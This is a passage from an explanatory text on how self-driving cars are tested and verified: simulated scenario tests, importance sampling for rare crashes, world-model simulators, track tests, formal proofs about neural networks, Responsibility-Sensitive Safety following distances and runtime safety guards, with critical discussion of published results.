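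The next step is to find out which values occur on real roads. For the companion paper, *Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded traffic. They rated the difficulty of each combination of gap and speed by the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. If reaction time is ignored, a car closing a gap d at speed v must slow down at v²/(2d). For a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of 10 metres, that is a mild 1.25 metres per second squared, and doubling the closing speed quadruples it.

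Liu and colleagues left out cases that required hardly any braking or harder braking than human drivers had managed in the recordings. They concentrated their tests where the car would have to brake about as hard as the hardest-braking 1% of human drivers. They ran each of the resulting 36 cut-in tests three times and counted any collision as a failure.

Testers can also score near misses, for example by the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if they kept their speed and course. With such measures, testers don't have to define correct driving for every situation, which *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) considers infeasible. Its example is a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. The paper instead estimates the probability that a safety measure falls below a threshold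 in normal traffic.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. It passed the tests for 6 of 14 driving skills, including cut-ins and traffic lights. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and collided with oncoming cars that strayed into its lane in 71%.

The testers chose these cases for their difficulty, so the percentages are not failure rates for public roads. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator behind this work, makes the same objection to crash rates from any predefined set of scenarios. A pass also does not mean that the failure rate is zero. Even if the 108 cut-in runs were independent random draws from the tested range, zero collisions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 2.7% in such cut-ins.

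Liu and colleagues count each pass as evidence about a range of similar cases, because they assume that a car which passes one case will very probably pass others like it. The harder the case, the smaller the range. In the cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure within that range to zero. This assumes continuity, which software lacks according to the National Research Council. Liu and colleagues' own results include a counterexample. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck only when another car was in a particular position relative to it. Tests with the other car slightly further forward or back could have missed the fault. Ruling out such hidden failures would take a mathematical proof that covers the whole range.

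### Searching for failures

Engineers can have a program search for test cases instead of choosing every one by hand. In adaptive stress testing, which Koren, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied to self-driving cars in 2018, a learning program controls the car's surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements, and searches for a crash. Its score goes up if a crash happens and down for every improbable step on the way, so the search favours the most likely crash it can find.

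Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, also ran a search that rewarded crashes regardless of how likely they were. The program controlled the eight nearest cars. In one crash, three of them boxed in the self-driving car from different sides. An engineer can study how the car responded, but the result is no evidence that real drivers will ever do this, or that it deserves attention before a more ordinary fault.

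These searches suit opaque models because they need only the car's inputs and outputs. But a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may have covered the wrong scenarios or stopped too early.

### Replaying crashes that happened

Real crashes are another source of scenarios. In 2021, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017, and simulated Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind and the outcome did not change.

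These situations are known to be realistic because they come from fatal crashes. In both known fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, the Waymo was hit from behind, which also fits the pattern.

But a collection of human crashes contains no crashes that only a computer would cause. The Chandler crashes would not include anything like the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco. The study therefore estimates how many past crashes the software would prevent, but not how many new ones it would cause. Reconstruction also requires assumptions about details that police did not record, and the company tested its own product.

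### Estimating a rate with importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate, testers have to correct for having made danger more common. They can do this with importance sampling, which counts each crash in proportion to how likely its circumstances are on real roads. After n simulated runs, the estimated probability of a crash is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for everything the surrounding traffic does in run i, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that traffic behavior on real roads, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. The ratio P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the weight of the run.

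Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 is dangerously close and the car crashes in a tenth of those, so the probability of a crash is one in a million per cut-in. As with Kalra and Paddock's road deaths, estimating this to within 20% at 95% confidence requires about 96 crashes, which would take about 96 million ordinary runs. If the tester makes close cut-ins 1,000 times as common, or one in 100 runs, 96 crashes take only about 96,000 runs. The tester then weights each crash by 1/1,000 to correct for the extra close cut-ins, which gives an estimate of (96 × 0.001)/96,000, or one in a million.

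If she tested only close cut-ins, about 860 runs would be enough, but she would never see a crash in an ordinary cut-in. Feng and colleagues rule out such a test by requiring that every situation in which the car could crash have a positive probability of being tested.

A test can give a kind of crash a positive probability that is still too small for the crash to appear reliably. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because it fails to recognise an unusual truck. Its true crash probability is then two in a million. The test with 96,000 runs has a 91% chance of producing no crash of this kind, in which case the tester reports about one in a million with a reassuringly narrow interval. In the other 9% of tests, usually one such crash appears, with about 1,000 times the weight of the others, and the estimate jumps to more than 11 in a million. The average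 over many repeated tests would be correct, but most single tests would give about half the true value.

The choice of which situations to make more common matters a great deal when nobody can explain the model, because the tester has to guess where it will fail. Liu and colleagues make this choice using a model of human driving as a stand-in for the car, but a learned system may fail where a person would not. They also note that failures occur in routine driving, and cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

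### Longer drives and the curse of rarity

The weights become harder to control as the simulated drive gets longer. In the tests of Feng and colleagues, each surrounding car can choose among 33 actions every tenth of a second, and the weight of a run is the product of P/q over these choices. Making one manoeuvre 1,000 times more likely reduces the weight to a thousandth, and doing this three times in a run reduces it to a billionth. Liu and Feng explain that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few road users.

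Learning which manoeuvres to use might help, but it runs into what Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. The events of interest are so rare that most data contain almost no information about them. A program that learns to cause crashes adjusts itself using the results of many runs, nearly all of which contain nothing relevant. Random variation from these uneventful runs obscures the information from the few useful ones. Under the assumptions of their theorem, if one run in a million is informative, the learning signal from all the runs has at least a million times the variance of the signal from the informative runs alone.

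Feng and colleagues' proposed remedy is dense reinforcement learning, which removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. In the search with eight cars, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The program then learned to cause crashes, while a conventional version trained on all the data made no progress.

To estimate a rate, they trained a network to decide when one nearby car should do something dangerous, while the others behaved as in recorded traffic. Because the network intervenes at only a few moments, most of the ratios in the product stay at or near 1. The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

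| Setting | Tests in ordinary simulated traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a Michigan highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
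| Real car at Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

For the 400-metre highway test, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the results agreed with the weighted results from the trained traffic. The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent. The number of tests needed would have fallen by the same factor if the weights had been constant, but they varied, so it fell by a factor of 2,100.

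They also tried training the network on the altered traffic it was generating, but that version underestimated the crash rate. They could detect the error because they had ordinary runs for comparison, which a tester using the method to avoid such runs would lack.

The reductions on the two tracks are much larger, but no one checked them by driving 25 million real laps. All the figures in the table also compare one way of using simulated traffic with another. They show that the method reaches the simulator's result quickly, but whether that result holds on public roads depends on P.

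### When the assumed traffic is wrong

In the cut-in example, the tester believed that one cut-in in 100,000 was dangerously close. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the car's real crash probability is one in 100,000. But all her weights are ten times too small, so she still reports one in a million, plus or minus 20%. The interval doesn't widen because it covers only random variation in the simulated runs, and a million more runs would only narrow it around the wrong number.

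Errors of this size are easy to make. An event that occurs in one cut-in out of 100,000 has an 89% chance of being absent from a collection of 11,701 cut-ins. Measuring its frequency to within 20% would take about 9.6 million recorded cut-ins. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) warned that the available recordings often contain only typical behaviour. The assumed frequencies are therefore least reliable for rare behaviour, which matters most in these tests.

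This problem is still more manageable than measuring the car's crashes directly, because anyone can record human traffic, from roadside cameras or other vehicles, before the self-driving car is ready. A good traffic model also remains usable when the developer updates the car's software. The developer can run each new version through the same simulated traffic and compare it with the old one, which gives useful evidence on whether the update did harm. Errors in the traffic model may affect both versions, but they cancel out only if the versions fail in similar situations.

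Liu and colleagues (2026) produced the missing rare behaviour by simulating human error. Each simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which leads to dangerous lane changes and drivers running red lights. They then adjusted how often each error occurred until the simulated crashes resembled real crash statistics. They assumed that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes it causes. Because this is roughly true only for small changes, they made the adjustment in repeated steps.

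The resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data from 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's. These matches are partly the result of the adjustment, so they are weaker evidence of the simulator's fidelity than the confirmation that Liu and colleagues take them to be. The crashes generated in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also closely match the real mix of crash types, but that mix was one of the inputs. A stricter check would adjust the simulator with one city's crashes and then use it to predict another's.

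A related problem with road tests is that two drives rarely contain the same mix of situations. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to detect these differences and correct performance figures for them.

### How far simulated crash rates can be trusted

In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps took 936 hours of computing on several machines and revealed faults that nobody had planned to look for. Besides getting stuck in the roundabout, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light. Its prediction module did not account for traffic lights, so it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

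The crash rate is less certain than the faults. The earlier study by Feng and colleagues also tested Autoware at Mcity, and its 21 million ordinary tests imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests. For that to equal the later study's 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, each test would have to be less than a metre long. The two studies used different versions of Autoware and different traffic models, so both figures could be right. But a simulated crash rate evidently depends on both the software and the assumed traffic, and someone who quotes it as a property of the car alone could be off by a factor of a thousand.

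In the newer study, the testers acknowledge simplifying the test by giving Autoware the exact positions of all other road users instead of making it detect them with its sensors. The estimate therefore leaves out every crash that starts with a failure of perception. Such a test could not have found the detector that ignores skateboarders, or the changing labels that preceded the death in Tempe.

None of these studies compares a self-driving car's simulated crash rate with its later crash rate on public roads. Waymo could make this comparison. If it published a predicted rate of injury crashes before a software release, it could check the prediction to within about 20% after its fleet had driven 143 million miles, which would take eight to nine months at the current pace. The software would probably change in that time, but a prediction that held across several versions would be good evidence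 that the simulator is accurate. A prediction about crashes without injuries could be checked sooner.

### World models as simulators

An end-to-end model needs images, so a simulator that supplies only the positions of other cars cannot test it. One solution is to reconstruct a scene from recorded sensor data and generate the images the car's cameras would have captured from a slightly different path. These images get worse when the car strays far from the recorded path. Developers have therefore turned to world models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, and then generate new scenes.

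*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes such a model, trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The driving software chooses a path, and the simulator moves the car along it. OmniDreams then generates the next camera images from a sketch of the lanes and road users, a text description of the weather and light, and its own previous images. The driving software uses these images to choose its next path. This closed loop matters because braking late, for example, changes the situation the car faces next.

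To validate the simulator, NVIDIA tested four driving systems on 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with images reconstructed from recordings. The systems ranked in the same order both times by collisions and departures from the road. This doesn't fully support NVIDIA's conclusion that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy of the real world for this purpose. Three of the four systems were the same model with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. A random ranking of four systems would also match one time in 24. And OmniDreams was compared with another simulator, though a good one close to the recorded path.

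The comparison counted an incident only if the car was within four metres of that path. World models are most useful outside this range, where reconstruction fails. There, NVIDIA compared the overall statistics of generated and real video, and OmniDreams matched real video much more closely than reconstruction did. But video that matches real footage overall can still make a pedestrian in fog easier or harder to detect than on the road. The generated video also drifted further from real footage during a 20-second run. Its score on the same kind of measure was almost three times as bad in the last five seconds as in the first five.

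The model also introduces a delay because it generates images in batches of about half a second, and the driving software has to commit to a path for each batch. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about seven metres in that time, which can determine whether it hits a child who runs into the road.

Waymo has a similar tool, the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera and lidar data. Waymo (2026) calls its simulations "hyper-realistic", and a company spokeswoman told TTNews that the model can explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". Examples in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* include elephants and tornadoes.

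Such scenes can expose failures, but they do not produce a failure rate on their own. Importance sampling requires the real probability of each scene, and requesting a scene, such as an elephant on the road, does not provide that probability.

A more serious problem is that engineers are now using one opaque model to test another. They cannot read the world model's weights to find out whether it renders headlight reflections on wet asphalt correctly. If both models learned from video with few skateboarders, the simulator may draw only the kind of skateboarder that the car already recognises. NVIDIA's results show that this concern is practical, because the best of the four driving systems was built from OmniDreams itself. That system also came first in the reconstructed scenes, so shared training does not explain its whole advantage, but a developer who tested only in OmniDreams could not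 know this.

A failure in a generated scene is more useful than a pass. After a failure, engineers can examine the images, decide whether the scene is plausible, and stage something similar with a real car. A pass might mean the car is safe or that the simulator made the scene too easy, and it gives engineers nothing in particular to examine.

### What a test track adds

On a track, the brakes, tyres, sensors and computing delays are real. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 at Mcity with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. In one scenario, a dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path. In the other, a dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk. Both dummies were mounted on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over. The testers added only a satellite positioning receiver to the Tesla and used it to start the dummies at the right moment.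 The car had to detect the dummies with its own cameras.

The Tesla passed all ten tests. The experiment shows that outsiders can test a commercial car without access to its software, but it provides little evidence about the car's safety, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a demonstration. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in such situations. The Tesla was also travelling at only about 20 miles per hour.

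Staging hundreds of encounters with dozens of dummies is impractical, so the Michigan researchers also used augmented reality. A Lincoln running Autoware drove around the empty track while a simulator sent it the positions of virtual cars. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but "hit" it. This method tests whether the real car can carry out its decisions in time, without putting anyone at risk. It does not test the sensors, which cannot detect the virtual cars. The facility can also draw virtual cars into the camera images, which would test perception too but raise the question again of how realistic the images are.

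Track tests are therefore most valuable as a check on simulation. If the real car stops two metres later than the simulated one in the same scenario, engineers know how far off their simulator is. Liu and colleagues report only that the Lincoln's crashes were consistent with those in simulation, and do not compare the rates.

### Training for the test

A fixed public test gradually loses its value because developers can prepare for it. Researchers used nuScenes, a public data set, to score driving models by how closely their planned paths matched those of human drivers. Sural and Rajkumar (2026) note in *DriveSafer* that simple networks given no camera or lidar data outperformed the leading systems on this test. A car's recent motion evidently reveals so much about its next few seconds that a model can score well without any data about its surroundings.

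NAVSIM, a newer test, also checks for collisions and for leaving the road, and blind models do badly on it. Its average score can still mislead. Sural and Rajkumar examined a leading model that scored 88.1 out of 100 and found that it failed catastrophically in 653 of 12,146 cases, by colliding, leaving the road or going the wrong way. Their changes cut the number of failures to 340 but raised the average by only 2.2 points, so a developer who looked only at the average might have dismissed the improvement.

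A test can become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody cheats. Suppose an inadequate version of the software has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tries 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. She may honestly believe that this version is adequate.

Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by changing the traffic on every lap, so that the car never meets exactly the same test twice. A developer therefore cannot prepare for particular cases, but could still prepare the car for the simulator. TeraSim is open source, and a car trained in it could learn to rely on quirks of its simulated drivers, such as the way they overlook their neighbours. An independent tester would have to keep part of the traffic model secret, or replace it from time to time, and then show that the new results are comparable with the old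 ones.

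## Mathematical proof and safety rules around a learned driver

Engineers can simulate a car in a thousand densities of fog and still miss a failure that occurs between two of them. A mathematical proof can cover every density in a range. Engineers call this approach formal verification, and they use it on self-driving cars in two ways. They can prove something about the trained network itself, or they can leave the network unexplained, constrain its driving with simple rules, and prove that a car obeying those rules avoids certain crashes.

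### What a proof about a neural network covers

A proof about a neural network shows that every input in one set produces an output in another set, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the first set. The first set might contain all images between a clear view and a foggy one, and the second all steering angles that keep the car in its lane.

Most of the networks in this research consist largely of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose a toy steering network has a single input, the fog strength s, which runs from 0 to 1, and two ReLU neurons:

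a = max(0, 2s)

b = max(0, 2s − 1)

drift = a − 2b

The drift is the steering error in degrees, and the car can tolerate 1.5 degrees either way. In clear air (s = 0), the drift is 0. In full fog (s = 1), a is 2 and b is 1, so the drift is 0 again. Halfway between (s = 0.5), a is 1 and b is 0, so the drift is 1 degree. Someone who tested only the two ends would think fog had no effect.

The simplest method of proof, interval bounds, passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. If s is between 0 and 1, then a is between 0 and 2, and b is between 0 and 1. The drift is therefore between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too wide to prove the limit of 1.5 degrees, because it combines the largest a with the smallest b, which occur at different levels of fog.

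Cutting the range of s into four equal pieces completes the proof. In the first two pieces, the drift is between 0 and 1. In the third, where s is between 0.5 and 0.75, a is between 1 and 1.5 and b is between 0 and 0.5, so the drift is between 0 and 1.5. In the fourth, it is between −0.5 and 1. The drift therefore never exceeds 1.5 degrees.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on s. In this range, b always lies between the straight lines (2s − 1)/2 and s. Replacing b with these lines shows that the drift is at most 2s − (2s − 1) = 1 and at least 2s − 2s = 0, which is the exact range, found without any cutting. The leading verification programs, or verifiers, use such lines for many thousands of neurons and adjust their slopes to tighten the bounds.

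If the car could tolerate only 0.8 degrees, no method could prove it safe, because it would be unsafe at s = 0.5. A verifier can produce a proof or a counterexample, or it can fail to reach an answer because its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time.

### From aircraft warnings to camera images

A network of ReLU neurons is a linear formula once we know which neurons are switched on. But 300 neurons can be on or off in about 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose 45 small networks advise the aircraft when and how sharply to turn. For example, they checked whether the network advises a strong right turn if another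 aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

These networks suit formal proof because they have only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its direction. A condition such as "near and approaching from the left" translates into a range of distances and a range of angles.

Marabou succeeded Reluplex in 2019, and since 2020 researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Marabou did not take part, and the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable straight-line bounds with repeated splitting of the problem.

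The competition's problems range from the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights each, to an image classifier with 138 million. Some of the 18 problems for the large classifier let only a single pixel change, so its inclusion doesn't show that the tools can prove everything an engineer would like to know about it. The competition also includes two vision transformers, a type of network common in newer driving models, but their designers shrank them to about 70,000 weights to make verification feasible. These small transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

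The verifier can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes one set of problems designed to test whether the verifiers are sound. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second. A developer who wanted to use such a program in a safety case would also have to show that its proofs are reliable. Rounding is a smaller problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so Ladner and colleagues had to change their rules for borderline counterexamples.

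### Proving steering between the test conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied this kind of proof to end-to-end steering in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained four small networks, each with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each network turned the image from one front camera into a steering angle, while a conventional controller held the speed at 20 miles per hour. Two networks drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial road. On each road, one network had trained only in clear conditions, and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

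To describe fog mathematically, the researchers took two images from the same position, one clear and one foggy, and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear)

As in the toy example, s runs from 0 to 1, so the verifier handles one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. It divided the range of s into 16 pieces at each position and bounded the steering in each piece. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% over the limit.

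The limit on steering error is based on the width of the lane. A steering error of δ radians that lasts for T seconds moves a car sideways by about v²T²δ/(2L), where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. The simulated car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side. The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds, which gives a limit of about 0.84 degrees. They compared this limit with the network's average steering error over the whole route, measured against its own steering in clear conditions.

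Excluding the clear conditions, for which there was nothing to prove, this produced 12 results to compare with simulated driving. The verifier certified five cases, and the car had stayed in its lane in all five. In the seven cases it did not certify, the car had left its lane in five and stayed in it in two. All six highway results agreed with the simulations, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had chosen T from the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on that road. They used the same T on the arterial road, where four of the six results agreed.

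The two disagreements, for fog and night driving on the arterial road, are not mistakes by the verifier. The proof allowed the fog to have a different strength at each of 133 positions. The verifier found a pattern that pushed the average error about 18% over the limit, though no single strength along the whole road did so. With ten possible strengths at each position, there would be 10¹³³ patterns, and the calculation covered all of them in a few minutes.

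It also found larger errors at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at either end of the range. For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, the average error was 69% of the limit in full-strength fog but 101% at a fog strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at a strength of 0.60. Both cases would have passed a check that used only the full-strength images.

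Ghalan and colleagues think this explains why the car left its lane in both conditions. But it left the lane in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun, where the calculated errors were within the limit. The averaging may explain this mismatch. The 133 positions were 1.6 seconds apart, and by the researchers' formula a steering error can push the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds. One badly handled bend might therefore affect only one or two positions and barely change the average for the route. Errors to the left and right in different bends would also cancel out.

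Another limit of this kind of certificate is that it doesn't guarantee the car stays in its lane. In one certified case, with low sun on the arterial road, the network trained in all conditions strayed 2.19 feet from the centre of the lane, which used up the entire margin. The proof covered only how far low sun changed the steering, and this network already strayed by 1.30 feet in clear conditions.

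The proof also depends on the blended images, which only approximate real conditions. An equal mix of a daytime and a night image is not quite dusk, and real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The researchers left out rain because it changes randomly from moment to moment, which blending two images cannot capture. They have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths where the calculation found the largest errors. That would be the natural next test, since it would show whether the proof can reveal failures that simulation has missed.

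### No formula for a pedestrian

Most proofs about image networks concern much smaller changes, in which each pixel of one image varies a little. In the competition's vision-transformer problems, each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image can shift up or down by one brightness level out of 255. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits, all of which would look the same to a person. A proof of this kind for an image of a pedestrian does not cover an image of the same pedestrian one step further to the left.

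Allowing bigger changes does not solve the problem. Ghalan and colleagues point out that if the allowed pixel changes are large enough to produce a night-time image, they can also produce images that no camera could. The verifier would probably find a counterexample among these, which would be little evidence of how the model behaves on real roads.

To prove that a detector finds all pedestrians, an engineer would first have to define the set of all images that contain one. Engineers lack this specification, and making verification faster would not provide it.

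One way to get closer is to describe images by the inputs to a network that generates them. In another set of competition problems, a generator draws the view of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. An engineer can then check whether a second network estimates the distance correctly for every combination of these numbers within stated ranges. The proof covers every image the generator can draw from those ranges, but engineers still have to test whether these images resemble what a real camera would record, as they do with world models.

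Formally verifying a perception network is therefore most useful when engineers already know what might vary and can describe it with a few numbers. A proof can then replace many tests. Verification helps much less with Koopman's long tail of rare hazards, because engineers have to think of a hazard before they can describe it.

### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, defined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS uses speeds and distances, which are much easier to put into formulas than pedestrians are. It turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into limits that a computer can check. These limits don't depend on how the car chooses its path, so they can also apply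 to a learned driver that nobody can explain.

The rule for following another car starts from the worst case. The front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule assumes for any car. It stops after a distance of v_f²/(2b_max).

The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time. It covers v_rρ + ½aρ² before it starts to brake, and its speed has risen to v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_min or harder and needs at most (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The safe gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

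d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until they stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. During the response time, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 metres per second. It then needs at most 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs at least 25. The safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

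If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the safe gap falls by almost half, to about 24 metres. The proof that this gap is safe holds only if the car brakes at least that hard. If the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 12 metres per second, or 28 miles per hour.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds properly will never hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. Responding properly means that whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car starts braking within the response time and continues until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. They take each dangerous episode of the drive in turn and show that it ends without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proved that the rules for movement along the lane prevent collisions, using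 KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about systems that combine software and motion.

The car has a separate acceleration limit for every other road user, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all of them. This keeps the calculation simple enough to repeat many times a second.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the numbers. If the car had to allow for the car in front stopping instantly, it would need a gap of 68 metres, which would hold up traffic or invite others to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to help set the values. But the car in front can stop almost instantly if it hits something, or swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle. Under RSS, the car behind may assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance, so these cases can lead to a crash for which neither of the colliding drivers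 is responsible under the rules.

RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, because no rule can stop another driver from running into it. The guarantee therefore depends on how RSS defines responsibility. For example, RSS allows a car to assume that a person hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly cut across its path, but the girl in Santa Monica did. The proof cannot determine whether 17 miles per hour was too fast beside a school, because that depends on how much the car should assume about hidden children, which people must decide.

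### A guard on the learned driver's commands

Rules like these can run in the car as a runtime guard, a separate component that checks what the learned driver is about to do. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues added one to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end research model, without retraining it (*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, 2026). The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed.

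Each rule sets a limit on steering or on acceleration and braking, based on the current situation. For a red light at distance d, the guard calculates √(2bd), the highest speed from which the car can still stop if it brakes at b. At 20 metres from the line with braking of 4 m/s², this is 12.6 m/s. If the car is going faster, the rule requires braking. The guard then executes the permitted command closest to the model's output, so a command that already satisfies every rule is unchanged. Engineers can trace each intervention to a particular rule even though they cannot explain the model's output.

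The experiment used Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with rare hazards. The two routes in each of its 100 pairs present the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones. The experiment ran each route three times.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar objects | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar objects | 70.7% | 81.3% |
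| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with driving that was too slow | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped most where the model was least reliable, which is what a developer would want. The gain in clean routes with unfamiliar objects is hard to attribute to chance. The drop in vehicle collisions is weaker evidence, since they fell only from 14 to 10 over 300 runs. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran only the guarded version themselves and took the results without the guard from a public leaderboard. Both versions used the same trained weights, but running them on the same computers would have made the comparison more reliable.

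Because the guard can only make the car slower or more restrained, more routes ran out of time. On Bench2Drive, another simulated test on which the model already did well, the share of clean routes fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The paper proposes that tests should count a cautious stop separately from a collision. This is reasonable for simulated routes, but stopping on a real road is not always safe. When the model steered into the oncoming lane, the guard found no acceptable command and stopped the car there. The Waymo that stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge caused a crash, though nothing hit it.

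The guard could rely on known braking and clean rules in the simulator, but a commercial system has to deal with many more situations. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance as an open problem in end-to-end driving.

### When the guard relies on the same perception

The guard gets most of its information from the network it is supposed to check: the network's list of detected objects, its map of the scene and its planned path. It also uses radar measurements. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard cannot apply its pedestrian rule. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that their safety argument holds only if the perception system detects the hazard correctly.

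This limits what any guard can achieve. Suppose the car fails to detect the hazard in 40 of every 100 dangerous errors, and detects it but plans badly in the other 60. Even a perfect guard that uses the same detections can prevent at most 60. A guard with a rule against passing stopped school buses would not have helped in Austin in January 2026 either, because it would have relied on the same wrong answer from the remote assistant.

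A guard with its own source of information can do more. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues let radar trigger braking for any solid object on the planned path, whether or not the network recognised it. In one test, the model accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car. The radar rule ignores objects away from the planned path so that the car doesn't brake for every parked car and lamp post. The rule could have helped in Tempe, where the software detected something but kept changing its label. It would be less useful for a pedestrian about to step off the pavement, because then the car has to recognise the object as a person.

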